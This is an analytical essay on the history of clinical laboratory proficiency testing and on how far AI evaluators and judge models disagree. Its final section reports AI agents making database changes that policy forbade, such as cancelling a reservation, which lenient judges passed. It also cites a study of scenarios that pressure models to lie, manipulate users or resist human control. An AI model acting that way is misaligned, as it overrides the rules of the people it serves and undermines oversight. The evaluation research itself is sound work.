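The producer, Jay McMullen, wrote to 43 mail-order laboratories outside New York State under the name of a cooperating physician, and asked for containers for six routine tests. Thirteen did not reply, and another 13 advised having most of the tests done locally. The other 17 sent containers. New York City's Bureau of Laboratories prepared specimens and airmailed them, while four hospitals in the city tested samples of the same material for comparison. The mail-order laboratories had no reason to think that the specimens were a test. CBS gave figures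 for four of the six:

| Test | Hospital laboratories | Mail-order laboratories that did the test |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a bacterium | *Salmonella*, a cause of typhoid and food poisoning | None identified *Salmonella* |
| Blood clotting time | Normal | 50% to 53% below normal |
| Acid phosphatase, a sign of prostate cancer | Normal | 25% reported an abnormal result |
| Blood sugar | Abnormally high | Four reported a normal result; 71% were outside the hospitals' range by 20% to 104% |

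CBS reported that 15 of the 17 laboratories (88%) were wrong on at least one test. That figure exaggerates how often a single test was wrong, because one error was enough for a laboratory to be counted. If all 17 had attempted all six tests and their errors were unrelated, an error rate of 30% per test would have been enough to produce it. The errors were also unevenly spread, since every laboratory that attempted the bacterial specimen got it wrong. When CBS sent that test to five more laboratories in the New York area, all five failed, and so did one of the three hospitals it used for comparison.

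The comparison also could not separate poor analysis from damage in the mail. The hospitals were in the city where the Bureau prepared the specimens, whereas the mail-order laboratories received theirs after a flight. The clotting results suggest damage in transit, because careless laboratories would be unlikely to make errors of almost the same size. Having the hospitals test a second set of specimens that had been mailed out and back would have separated the two causes. Louis Winkelman, a consultant to a Brooklyn mail-order laboratory, argued on the third broadcast that properly prepared specimens traveled well and that the laboratories were to blame. The cause made little difference to patients, whose specimens also went by mail.

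The second broadcast covered something closer to fraud. Physicians working with CBS sent 12 bottles of water colored yellow to a laboratory in Flagstaff, Arizona, for a urine hormone test. All 12 reports listed sizable amounts of hormones in seven categories, no two agreed, and all recommended nutritional supplements. Salesmen for a supplement company then contacted the physicians.

In the broadcasts, CBS said it did not know how typical the results were, and Cronkite pointed out that community laboratories did most of the country's testing. The 13 laboratories that had turned down most of the tests were probably among the more careful, and their caution kept them out of the results. United Medical Laboratories, an Oregon firm that CBS had neither tested nor named, sued for more than $10 million. It disputed the implication that the errors were typical of the business, but not the errors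 themselves. Johnsen and two other appeals judges ruled against the firm on free speech grounds.

### Medicare's conditions for payment

Medicare began in July 1966. It paid for tests by independent laboratories (those outside hospitals and physicians' offices) and allowed the government to set standards for these laboratories. Bierman, Myers and colleagues worked for the Public Health Service, which helped run the program. In *Certifying Independent Laboratories Under Medicare*, they call the law behind these standards the first to authorize federal regulation of health services.

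The conditions mainly set qualifications for directors, supervisors, technologists and technicians, and generally accepted more years of experience in place of education. They also covered space, equipment, safety and records. State agencies inspected the laboratories and recommended whether to approve them. For the first nine and a half months, Medicare paid every independent laboratory that sent a bill, even if no one had inspected the laboratory. By October 20, 1967, the government had approved 2,527 laboratories and turned down 200.

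Directors without a degree could qualify by examination, and directors with a degree could take parts of it to add another specialty. In 1967, 457 directors took at least one part, and 70 of them failed to qualify their laboratories. To pass clinical chemistry, a director had to answer 36 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. A good score showed that the director understood the methods, but the laboratory might still report inaccurate calcium results.

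Proficiency testing became important in the Medicare rules partly because of a dispute over whether laboratory directors needed doctorates. The original conditions would have excluded directors without doctorates after June 1971. After laboratory organizations objected, the government agreed in February 1968 that directors who had already qualified could stay indefinitely if their laboratories took part in proficiency testing. From July 1968 a director without a doctorate had to pass in every specialty the laboratory offered. Other laboratories had to take part only if their state ran a program and opened it to them.

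The conditions did not apply to hospital laboratories. A hospital's laboratory qualified automatically if the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals, a private body, had approved the hospital, and Medicare could not hold other hospitals to higher standards than the Commission's. Brooke considered those standards far below Medicare's own and wrote that independent laboratories resented the difference. He estimated that American laboratories performed about 1.3 billion tests a year, including some 700 million in hospitals and more than 300 million in physicians' offices. That leaves at most 300 million, or a little under a quarter, for independent and public health laboratories combined.

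### Whether a quarter of all tests were wrong

In 1967 David Sencer, director of the National Communicable Disease Center (now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC), gave the Senate's antitrust subcommittee a summary of several proficiency testing studies. He concluded that results were wrong in "more than 25 percent of all tests analyzed by these studies". Brooke, who worked in the Center's licensing branch, quotes this conclusion.

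The last three words limit the claim to the specimens in the studies, but others left them out. Mahkorn quotes the sentence without them in her 1995 report for the Heritage Foundation. President Johnson (1967) limited the claim to some laboratories, saying in *Remarks Upon Signing the Partnership for Health Amendments of 1967* that as many as one in four of their tests had been wrong. According to a later report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the Center's officials estimated that 25% of all diagnostic test results were unreliable. That would be about 325 million unreliable results a year, based on Brooke's total.

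Sencer's evidence could not support a national rate. Brooke says only that the studies covered various fields of laboratory work, and doesn't name the studies or give their limits for acceptable error. A survey in Virginia shows how much those details affect the error rate. In 1968 the state invited its laboratories to join voluntary testing, and 87 of 191 did. The Virginia Board of Health's *Report of the Board of Health on the Study of Clinical Laboratories* (1969) gives an overall error rate of 5.8%, less than a quarter of Sencer's figure.

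| Field | Results | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 886 | 6.4% |
| Microbiology | 524 | 12.6% |
| Serology (antibody tests) | 1,027 | 1.8% |

In chemistry, the board counted a result as wrong if it was more than two standard deviations from the average of the other participants. This rule fails nearly 5% of normally distributed results whatever their quality, so it largely determined the 6.4%. We therefore can't conclude that Virginia's laboratories were four times as good as the ones Sencer described. The microbiology figure is more informative because a laboratory either correctly names the bacterium in a culture or does not.

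The overall error rate also depends on the mix of fields. If half of Virginia's results had come from microbiology and a quarter from each of the other two fields, the rate would have been 8.4%, even with no laboratory performing worse. Sencer's agency specialized in infectious disease, so its studies may well have included a larger share of microbiology than a typical hospital's workload.

A national error rate also has to reflect how many tests each laboratory performs. Suppose large laboratories perform 90% of a country's tests and get 5% of them wrong, and small ones perform the rest and get 30% wrong. The national error rate is 7.5%, but a survey that sends the same specimens to equal numbers of large and small laboratories would produce an error rate of 17.5%. Finkel and Miller warned against using the number of laboratories in a group to measure how much testing the group did. They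 also considered it invalid to extend their 1971 results to the rest of the country, because the laboratories had volunteered.

F. William Sunderman and other pathologists disputed the 25% figure at the time. According to Mahkorn, Sencer's reply contained no recent data and relied on results that Sunderman had collected 22 years earlier. She adds that 22 pathologists submitted testimony pointing out technical errors in the government's evidence, and that Congress passed the law anyway. Her source for the dispute is a 1992 article by Sunderman, so her account gives only his side.

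Some of Mahkorn's details are doubtful. She writes that Sencer testified to a House committee on May 2, 1967, while Brooke cites the Senate hearings. The catalog entry for the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Partnership for Health Amendments of 1967* (1967) confirms that House hearings opened that day, and Time's *In the Lab* describes medical experts criticizing laboratories before the Senate subcommittee. Sencer may have used the figure at both hearings. Mahkorn also calls Wilbur Cohen the secretary of health, education and welfare, but John Gardner held that post in 1967.

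The pathologists were right that data from the mid-1940s were a poor guide to laboratories in 1967, because results had become more consistent since then. But Sencer probably had other data too. Nearly two-thirds of the results in the 1946 survey reportedly failed, so an estimate based on that survey alone would have been much higher than 25%. The Center also had its own testing programs, which by 1967 included 75 laboratories in the Public Health Service's hospitals and clinics.

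Brooke recalls that some critics called the 25% figure too high, or said it applied to laboratories other than their own, while others called it too low. He thought the evidence gathered since 1965 had made it unnecessary to argue about the extent of the errors. But the extent still mattered, because the case for an expensive regulation depends partly on how many errors it could prevent. The evidence was good enough to show that many laboratories made serious mistakes, but not to estimate the national error rate.

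### The Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act of 1967

Johnson signed the Act on December 5, 1967, as part of a larger health bill. The House had passed its version by 394 votes to 8, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > House > Vote 137*. The margin is weak evidence of what members thought of laboratories, because the same bill extended federal health grants to the states and paid for alterations to hospitals.

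The Act required a federal license for laboratories that, in the words of a Congressional Research Service summary, "solicit or receive specimens in interstate commerce". It differed from the Medicare conditions in several ways:

| | Medicare conditions | 1967 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Independent laboratories that wanted Medicare payment | Independent and hospital laboratories that tested specimens from other states |
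| Main emphasis | Education and experience of staff | Accurate results, checked by proficiency testing and internal quality control |
| Penalty for failing | No Medicare payment | No license for interstate work |
| Who was exempt | Hospital laboratories | Laboratories in states with equally strict laws |

Both left out physicians who mainly tested their own patients. The Center accepted the College's accreditation in place of its own evaluation, and in 1970 Brooke wrote that no other private program had adjusted its standards to qualify.

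The Act applied to few laboratories. The National Bureau of Standards analyzed results from 268 licensed laboratories, about 2% of the 12,000 to 14,000 that Brooke estimated for the country. In Virginia, five laboratories were taking part in the interstate program. The licensed laboratories could still affect many patients, because a large mail-order firm ran far more tests than a typical hospital. Congress extended federal licensing to practically all laboratories only in 1988. That year, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported nearly 100,000 laboratories in physicians' offices alone.

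States also passed laws, partly because laboratories in a state with an equally strict law were exempt from the federal one. Only six states licensed laboratories in some form when Medicare began, and Brooke counted 19 a few years later. He thought some of these laws did little more than protect existing laboratories. Licensing could also be only loosely tied to accuracy. When the Virginia Board of Health counted the laboratories that would fail to qualify under a state bill, the count did not depend on their test results. It found that at least 32 of 174 would fail, 20 because they had no director or had not reported one, and 12 because the director had too little experience.

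### How much the surveys contributed

In 1947, Belk and Sunderman published a survey in which laboratories performed poorly, but nearly two decades passed before Congress took up laboratory standards. The College probably contributed to the delay by withholding its 1949 results, which left legislators without national figures.

Brooke gives the CBS program part of the credit for the bills on interstate laboratories, and the content of the law supports this. CBS had investigated laboratories that took specimens by mail, and Congress regulated laboratories that took specimens from other states. If Congress had been following the survey evidence, the obvious place to start would have been hospital laboratories, which performed more than half of all tests and had made serious errors in the surveys of the 1940s.

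Federal power over interstate commerce helps explain who needed a license. On the third CBS broadcast, George Larrick, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, said his agency had clear authority only if a diagnosis came with medicine or something similar shipped between states. Congress could fill that gap without regulating every local laboratory. But mail-order laboratories had done business across state lines before 1965, so interstate commerce does not explain why Congress acted when it did.

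Medicare would probably have brought in some standards even without the surveys, because a government about to pay for millions of tests has to decide which laboratories to pay. Medicare's first standards required degrees and experience, which the surveys had not measured, although the laboratory directors of 1946 had blamed poor training for their errors.

The surveys had more influence on how the government enforced its rules. By 1967 the College and other organizers had spent about two decades learning to prepare specimens, set target values and compare results, and both federal programs used that work. Without it, regulators would have had to rely more on diplomas and inspections. Sunderman himself opposed using proficiency testing in regulation, according to Mahkorn.

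## Whether survey results reflected or improved everyday work

From 1969, a laboratory that repeatedly did badly on specimens mailed by the federal government could lose its license for interstate work. Such a rule protects patients only if results on mailed specimens fairly reflect results on patients' blood, or if testing the specimens leads laboratories to improve their everyday work.

### Weak laboratories that stayed away

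A voluntary survey tends to make a country's laboratories look better than they are, because those with the most to hide can decline. During the 1971 national survey, a consulting pathologist told one hospital not to take part because its laboratory was not very good. Finkel and Miller counted how many laboratories of each kind remained at each stage:

| Type of laboratory | Contacted | Sent specimens | Returned both sets of results | Share of those contacted |
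|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family physicians | 300 | 101 | 26 | 9% |
| Internists | 496 | 251 | 164 | 33% |
| Independent, certified for Medicare | 200 | 148 | 106 | 53% |
| Small Medicare hospitals | 300 | 232 | 171 | 57% |
| Accredited hospitals | 222 | 215 | 177 | 80% |
| Licensed for interstate work | 257 | 248 | 208 | 81% |

Many of the missing laboratories had reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Some physicians did little or no testing, and 44 laboratories said that a shipment had never arrived. A few hospital administrators agreed to take part without telling the laboratory, whose staff threw the unexpected vials away. Another 64 laboratories lacked the time or staff, which is less reassuring because an overworked laboratory may also be inaccurate.

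The uneven losses also affect comparisons between types of laboratory. The accrediting commission told its hospitals they had to participate, while the family physicians came from a list of doctors who had expressed an interest in research, and fewer than one in ten completed the survey. Average chemistry results did not differ significantly between the types, but the physicians who finished were probably among the more careful ones. The survey could therefore have missed a real difference between physicians' offices and hospitals.

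### Special care for survey specimens

Participants knew which specimens came from the survey. Peterson and colleagues describe laboratories that tested these specimens several times and reported the average, gave them to the most experienced analyst, or compared answers with other laboratories before reporting. Federal rules later prohibited all three practices. Finkel and Rowen report that some licensed laboratories sent half of the specimen to a second laboratory for confirmation. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* repeats anecdotes of laboratories that stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments before testing a survey specimen.

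These practices generally make survey results better than everyday ones, but they hide different faults. Averaging four repeats halves the random error. In the earlier invented example, this would reduce the standard deviation of laboratory C's survey results from 9.5 milligrams to about 4.8, while its patients still received single results with the full scatter. Averaging would not hide laboratory B's fault, a weak standard solution that made every result 10% too high, but a telephone call to laboratory A could. On hearing that A had found 150, B's chemist might look again and report 152, and the organizer would see almost no bias. Patients' results would still be 10% too high unless the chemist also replaced the standard solution.

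A comparison of blood gas tests in New York State gives a rough idea of how much preparation can help. Rej (1995) reports in *Performance in Proficiency Testing* that laboratories received four sets of vials by mail, with time to recalibrate or replace an electrode, and a fifth from an inspector who arrived unannounced. They averaged 91.6% on the mailed sets and 87.6% on the inspector's set, a small difference but too consistent to be chance. The comparison may understate the effect of special care, because the staff knew both times that they were being tested. In two decades of reviewing test records, Rej had also seen special care lead to worse results because it took technicians out of their routine.

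### Specimens that differ from patients' blood

An artificial specimen can make laboratories look better or worse than they are. The water solutions used in 1949 made them look better because they were easier to analyze than blood. The dialyzed serum used in 1971 probably also flattered methods such as Folin-Wu, which respond to substances that dialysis removes.

Processing can also cause disagreement that would not occur with patients' blood. New York once sent its laboratories liquid human serum and freeze-dried serum in the same round, with similar concentrations where possible. These are the CVs between laboratories that Rej reports:

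| Analyte | Liquid serum | Freeze-dried serum |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Sodium | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Calcium | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Creatinine | 10.4% | 44.9% |
| HDL cholesterol | 11.4% | 52.1% |

If technicians had dissolved the powder in the wrong amount of water, glucose and sodium would have varied more as well. More likely, processing changed the serum in ways that interfered with some methods but not others. An organizer who had only the results from freeze-dried serum would have concluded that New York's laboratories measured creatinine very poorly.

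The 1971 estimate that 28% of laboratories could reproduce a correct result on both specimens therefore can't be converted into a figure for everyday work with a simple correction. Volunteering and special care probably raised the estimate. Dialysis may have raised it for some methods and lowered it for others, and Finkel and Miller's attempt to measure that effect was inconclusive.

### Rechecking patients' results in New York

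New York's health department later avoided all three problems. On annual visits, its inspectors collected portions of two patients' serum specimens that the laboratory had already tested for cholesterol or for theophylline, an asthma drug, along with the results it had reported. Nobody could give these specimens special care because the testing was over. The material was ordinary serum, and a weak laboratory could not easily decline. The state's own laboratory then analyzed the specimens by reference methods. More than 200 laboratories supplied results.

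| Cholesterol | Patients' specimens | State survey specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | +1.47% | about the same |
| Results within 10% of the reference value | 88% | about 85% |

Laboratories measured cholesterol at least as well in patients' specimens as in survey specimens. Their errors put 4.4% of patients' specimens in too low a category of heart disease risk and 2.4% in too high a one. For theophylline, every laboratory with substandard survey results also had substandard results on patients' specimens, and 94% of those with adequate survey results had adequate results on patients' specimens.

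This is the best evidence that survey results can reflect everyday work, though it covers only two analytes. Both keep well in storage and have good reference methods, and Rej chose calcium for the next study partly because laboratories found it harder to measure as accurately as medicine required. By the time the results were published, in 1989 and 1993, New York's laboratories had long experience of compulsory testing, so the results don't show whether a survey of volunteers in 1971 reflected everyday work. Some of the agreement may also be a coincidence, if special care improved the survey results by about as much as artificial specimens worsened them.

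The College of American Pathologists had similar evidence from daily quality control. Lawson, Tholen and colleagues (1995), in *The Validity of Proficiency Testing*, compared laboratories' survey results with their results on routine control specimens. Laboratories that read high on glucose controls also tended to read high in the survey, with a correlation of 0.79 across 156 laboratories. The correlation for precision was only 0.33. This difference would be expected if some laboratories averaged repeat measurements for the survey, because averaging reduces scatter but does not change bias. The weaker correlation does not prove that they did, however, because a few survey specimens also give a poor estimate of any laboratory's precision.

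### The first two years of the federal program

In the companion to the 1971 survey, Finkel and Rowen examined whether repeated testing improved results. They analyzed results for specimens that CDC had mailed every three months between July 1969 and the autumn of 1971. The results came from 268 licensed laboratories and several hundred others, most of which took part voluntarily.

For each result, they calculated the percentage difference from the reference laboratories' average. A cholesterol result of 185, for example, was 11% above the average of 166.5. They then grouped the results by how long each laboratory had been in the program instead of by calendar date, because newcomers' first attempts could otherwise have masked progress among longer-standing participants. They averaged the differences for each quarter of participation and looked for a trend.

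No meaningful change in overall accuracy was discernible for any analyte. The spread between laboratories narrowed for most analytes, but among licensed laboratories it did not narrow for creatinine or red blood cell counts.

The unchanged average is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one laboratory starts 10% too high and another 10% too low, and both cut their errors to 2%. Their average error is zero before and after, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4. If the laboratories' errors were fairly evenly balanced at the start, real improvement would narrow the spread and leave the average steady.

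The spread could also appear to narrow with experience without any improvement. The program at least tripled in size during the two years, so only laboratories that joined early could have many quarters of experience. If these laboratories were more consistent from the start, the spread would seem to narrow as experience increased. Finkel and Rowen assumed that early and late joiners were equally good, and they did not follow individual laboratories, which would have shown whether each one improved.

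The volunteers' results are some evidence that licensing penalties were not the main cause of the narrower spread. The volunteers, who had no interstate license to lose, started with a wider spread than the licensed laboratories for 10 of 13 analytes. After eight or nine quarters, their spread was narrower for seven.

The choice of method made a significant difference to average accuracy, but a supervisor's academic degree and a laboratory's participation in other programs did not. This is weak evidence against rules based on degrees, because the comparison used the same averages, in which high and low errors cancel. Laboratories with poorly qualified supervisors could have had much larger errors in both directions without affecting the result.

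### Bacteria and chemistry

The 1971 survey also tested whether laboratories could identify five common bacteria from pure cultures. Finkel and Miller sent the same five twice and changed the vial numbers the second time to catch anyone who copied the earlier answers. Two laboratories appear to have copied all five.

| Laboratories | Identifications | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate, in the CDC program | 1,021 | 7.6% |
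| Accredited hospitals | 1,639 | 15.8% |
| Independent, certified for Medicare | 778 | 17.9% |
| Physicians' offices | 308 | 20.8% |
| Small Medicare hospitals | 987 | 26.0% |
| All except interstate | 3,712 | 19.4% |

Laboratory size explains a little of the gap. Accredited hospitals and Medicare independents, the larger of the other laboratories, had a combined error rate of 16.5%, still more than twice the interstate laboratories' rate. In chemistry, however, the interstate laboratories did no better than these larger laboratories.

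Finkel and Miller concluded that the CDC program had considerably improved the identification of bacteria but had done relatively little for chemistry. They had no results from before the program began, so the interstate laboratories may already have been better at identifying bacteria. CDC licensed laboratories separately for each field, and a laboratory that struggled with bacteria could have chosen not to apply for that license. Better staff in general, or practice with mailed specimens and reporting forms, is a less likely explanation, because either should have helped in chemistry too, where the interstate laboratories had no advantage.

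An experiment in New York City gave similar evidence. Officials there offered workshops to laboratories that had consistently done poorly and compared them with similar laboratories that received no instruction. According to Finkel and Rowen's summary, laboratories that attended bacteriology workshops improved more than the comparison group, but those that attended chemistry workshops did not. Repeated testing alone also seemed to bring some improvement, but that is less convincing, because when officials pick laboratories for their bad results, some will do better next time by chance. The comparison group makes this much less of a problem for the workshop results.

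A likely reason for the difference is that identifying a bacterium depends heavily on what the technician knows. CDC sent written critiques for these tests, and a technician who has mistaken a *Streptococcus* for a *Staphylococcus* can learn from one which step tells them apart. A chemist who learns that a cholesterol result was 12% too high still has to find out whether the standard solution, the instrument or the method was at fault, and may then need to buy new equipment. CDC later gave laboratories more help in finding such faults. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes staff taking carefully checked samples to laboratories that had done badly in the mailed tests, to trace the source of the errors.

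### Why the College's participants improved

The College's later results look more favorable to testing. Lawson and colleagues report the share of unacceptable results in one of its programs, called EXCEL, between 1987 and 1993:

| Field | First year | Second | Third | Fourth | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemistry | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Drug levels | 6.8% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
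| Blood cell measurements | 6.0% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Common immunology | 8.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Longer enrollment was mostly associated with fewer unacceptable results. The contrast with the federal findings may come partly from the measure used here, which counts results that are too high or too low as unacceptable, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. But the figures alone do not prove that enrollment caused the improvement.

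Scores may have risen partly because weak laboratories dropped out. This happened after New York added a test for luteinizing hormone, which helps control fertility. Within four months the average score rose from 80.1% to 91.4%, and the number of failing laboratories fell from 19 to 6. Rej attributes this both to laboratories giving up the test and to improvement among those that kept it. Patients benefit when a bad laboratory stops offering a test, even though no laboratory has become more accurate.

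Dropout is unlikely to explain all of the improvement in the College's surveys. In its bacteriology surveys, the number of laboratories that Lawson and colleagues included fell from 5,574 in 1991 to 4,785 in 1994, while the average rate of unacceptable results fell from about 6.1% to 3.6%. If no new laboratories had joined and none of the remaining ones had improved, the 789 that left would have needed to average about 21%, more than three times the overall rate in 1991. Lawson and colleagues also tracked individual participants in EXCEL and found significant improvement over time.

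Better instruments and methods are a stronger rival explanation. To separate them from experience, the College's analysts tested the effects of calendar year and years enrolled in four fields over three overlapping periods. Calendar year had a significant effect in all 12 tests, but experience did in only five. Laboratories therefore improved mainly in ways that newcomers shared, which would be expected if everybody was buying better equipment or the organizers were sending out better specimens. Experience probably helped a little too, because its effect was significant in all four fields for 1991 to 1993, the period with the most laboratories. Lawson and colleagues present both effects as support for proficiency testing, but the evidence for experience is much weaker.

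Surveys may still have contributed to the better equipment. Peterson and colleagues note that laboratory managers use survey results to compare methods, and that methods with poor agreement or large biases tend to lose customers unless the manufacturer improves them. A laboratory that bought an improved instrument would benefit even if it had never taken part in a survey. Its improvement would show up as an effect of the calendar year, not of experience with surveys.

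Participants also become better at the survey itself. They learn to dissolve freeze-dried serum properly and to put the decimal point in the right place on the form, but these skills don't help patients. Peterson and colleagues describe College participants whose results improved fastest in the first three or four years, which suggests that some of the early gain was practice. But when laboratory directors reviewed repeated failures for the College, half of the investigations had led laboratories to find and correct a fault in an instrument, a method or another technical part of the work. Repairing an instrument improves patients' test results as well as survey results. The directors blamed the survey's format or materials for only 4.4% of the failures. They were judging their own laboratories, but unlike the directors of 1946, they were explaining particular results.

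Some laboratories did badly year after year in the College's chemistry surveys. From 1992 to 1994, 5.1% of participants were in the lowest-ranked group all three years, compared with the 0.8% expected if the rankings were random. The surveys were evidently detecting lasting differences between laboratories. Taking part was not enough to lift these laboratories out of the bottom group, but because the ranking was relative, some may have improved while others improved faster.

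Peterson and colleagues concluded in 2008 that no single study had unequivocally shown that participation reduces errors on patients' specimens. New York's recheck would have been a good way to test this. Inspectors could have collected already tested specimens from laboratories before they joined a program and again a year later, and done the same at laboratories that had not yet joined. Once the law made participation compulsory for most laboratories, few nonparticipants remained for comparison.

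## How far AI evaluators are known to disagree

Belk and Sunderman learned how far hospital laboratories disagreed by sending them identical specimens and leaving the whole analysis to each laboratory. Research on AI evaluators, the organizations and teams that test AI systems and report scores or verdicts, has mostly examined only grading. Researchers have several graders mark the same AI outputs and count how often they agree. This is like asking several technicians to read the color in the same tube, which would reveal errors in reading the color but not in preparing the specimen or the standard solution. Agreement between graders is therefore only part of the evidence on whether organizations agree.

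### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluator chooses a model, its exact version, and settings such as how long it may reason, then gives it test items through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run the model. A grader marks each output. The grader can be a person, a program that compares the output with a stored answer, or another AI model, called a judge model. A careful evaluator repeats the run because a model's output can vary between attempts. The evaluator then uses a rule to combine the marks into one score.

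In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a written description of a web application and has up to five hours to build it. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then operates the finished application in a browser and marks each step of several scripted tasks, such as creating an account and posting a message. A task passes if at least 90% of its steps pass. The application's score is the percentage of its tasks that pass, and the model's score is the average over 50 applications. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came first among 16 models with 61.8%.

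A second evaluator could get a different score for the same model by changing any of these choices. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 82% on the 23 easy applications, 58% on the 19 of medium difficulty and 13% on the 8 hard ones, so its overall score would have been 51% with equal numbers of each. The harness can also affect scores. In a trial with 20 applications, turning off the models' ability to see browser pages lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6.

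The rule for combining marks can magnify a small difference between judges. Suppose an application works perfectly, each task has ten steps, and a task passes if no more than one step fails. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of steps at random would pass 91% of the tasks, while one that wrongly fails 15% would pass only 54%. The judges differ by 10 percentage points on individual steps and by 37 points in the final score.

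Repeating only the grading can also give false confidence. Tran and colleagues had the judge mark the same six applications by Gemini 3.1 Pro five times. The average was 37.6%, with a standard error of 1.0 point. When the model built all six applications from scratch five times, the average was 19.4%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. An evaluator who only re-marked the first set would have reported a score almost twice the average of the fresh attempts, with a small margin of error. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the two averages were almost the same.

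### Four graders and 2,160 customer-service episodes

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four ways of grading AI agents (models that act through software tools). Im calls them evaluators, but one researcher ran all four on the same recorded episodes, so the study compares grading methods rather than organizations.

The episodes came from tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. Im ran 90 tasks with two agent models, under four safeguard settings, three times each, for a total of 2,160 episodes. These were the graders:

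- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer.
- A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the record of the agent's actions, then returns a pass or a fail.
- A second version of this judge also receives the company's written policy.
- A simple rule checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone when it did not. It uses no AI model.

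The benchmark's own scoring and the judge without the policy gave the same verdict on 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark's scoring failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. By these counts, the benchmark's scoring passed 53% of all episodes and the judge passed 96%, so two organizations that differed only in their choice of grader would have published those two figures for identical behavior.

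The two graders agreed on 56.2% of episodes, which is only slightly more than chance. If they had passed 53% and 96% of episodes at random, they would have agreed on about 53%.

When the judge graded each episode twice, its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. Some of this consistency is easy to achieve, because a judge that passed 96% of episodes at random would match itself on about 92%. More importantly, both gradings used the same model, instructions and transcript, so any leniency from these would affect both verdicts, just as laboratory B's weak standard solution affected every repeat of its glucose test.

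To find out which grader was more accurate, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 episodes without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the data or leave it alone. They then settled their disagreements in a meeting. The figures below are estimates of agreement with the final labels across all 2,160 episodes. The last row is the score a grader would get by passing every episode.

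| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Judge without policy | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Passing every episode | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The benchmark's own scoring was closer to the human labels on the request and on the decision about data. On both, the judge without the policy did barely better than a grader that passes everything. No grader beat that baseline on following the policy, and the human labelers also found this question hard. Their labels matched on only 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after they agreed on a clearer criterion and relabeled the episodes.

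The judge was lenient even with serious errors. In one episode, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The human labels identify 11 episodes in which the agent made a change it should not have made. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy, while the benchmark's scoring and the simple rule failed them all.

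GPT-4.1 mini was a small model from early 2025, so Im also tried stronger judges on the 120 labeled episodes. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels on 73.7% of requests but passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy to its instructions made it much stricter. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the human labelers considered correct in every respect.

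The benchmark's scoring used the stored answers, an advantage no judge had, but it still differed from the human labels on nearly one request in five. The two people who supplied those labels worked for the same company, and one of them had designed the study. But when Im recalculated the results using only the labels on which they had independently agreed, the benchmark's scoring still did much better than the judge on the request and on the decision about data.

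Im also found a fault in the test software. In some episodes, as a safeguard, another model checked each database change before it went through. In one of them, the checking model rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The software had passed on only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status appeared at about character 950. A setting like this could make two organizations disagree about an agent even if they used identical graders.

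### Severity and ranking

Judges can differ in severity, which is how high or low they mark overall, and still rank responses in the same order. If one judge gives three responses 4.6, 4.1 and 3.6 out of 5, and another gives them 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, their rankings are identical. But with a pass mark of 4, the first judge passes two responses and the second passes one.

Petrova and Burden (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that pressured a model to lie, manipulate a user or resist human control. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass. To check the judge, they had models from three companies score about 450 of the same transcripts.

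| Judge | Average score | Correlation with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | n/a |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.2 scored responses 0.63 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5 did, although the two largely agreed on which responses were better. That gap is larger than the 0.55 points spanned by the models ranked 6th to 18th in the main results, which were all scored by Claude Opus 4.5. If one organization used Claude Opus 4.5 and another used GPT-5.2, comparing their published scores could put two of these models in the wrong order. Using the same judge would cancel out most of the difference in severity, much as a steady bias cancels out when a patient stays with one laboratory.

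At a correlation of 0.77, about 59% of the variation in one judge's scores matches variation in the other's, so the two can still disagree about individual responses. The judges' reasons are less reliable than their scores, which makes a judge less suitable for diagnosing a model's faults than for ranking models. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed well with human raters on the scores of 50 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.84. But when the model and the raters marked which listed faults a response contained, their choices hardly overlapped.

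The disagreement in Vibe Code Bench was more than moderate. Tran and colleagues had four judge models and three people assess 18 applications over 1,401 steps. The people agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with one another on 86% to 88%, and with the people on 84% to 88%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the other three models on only 33% to 39%, and with the people on 36% on average.

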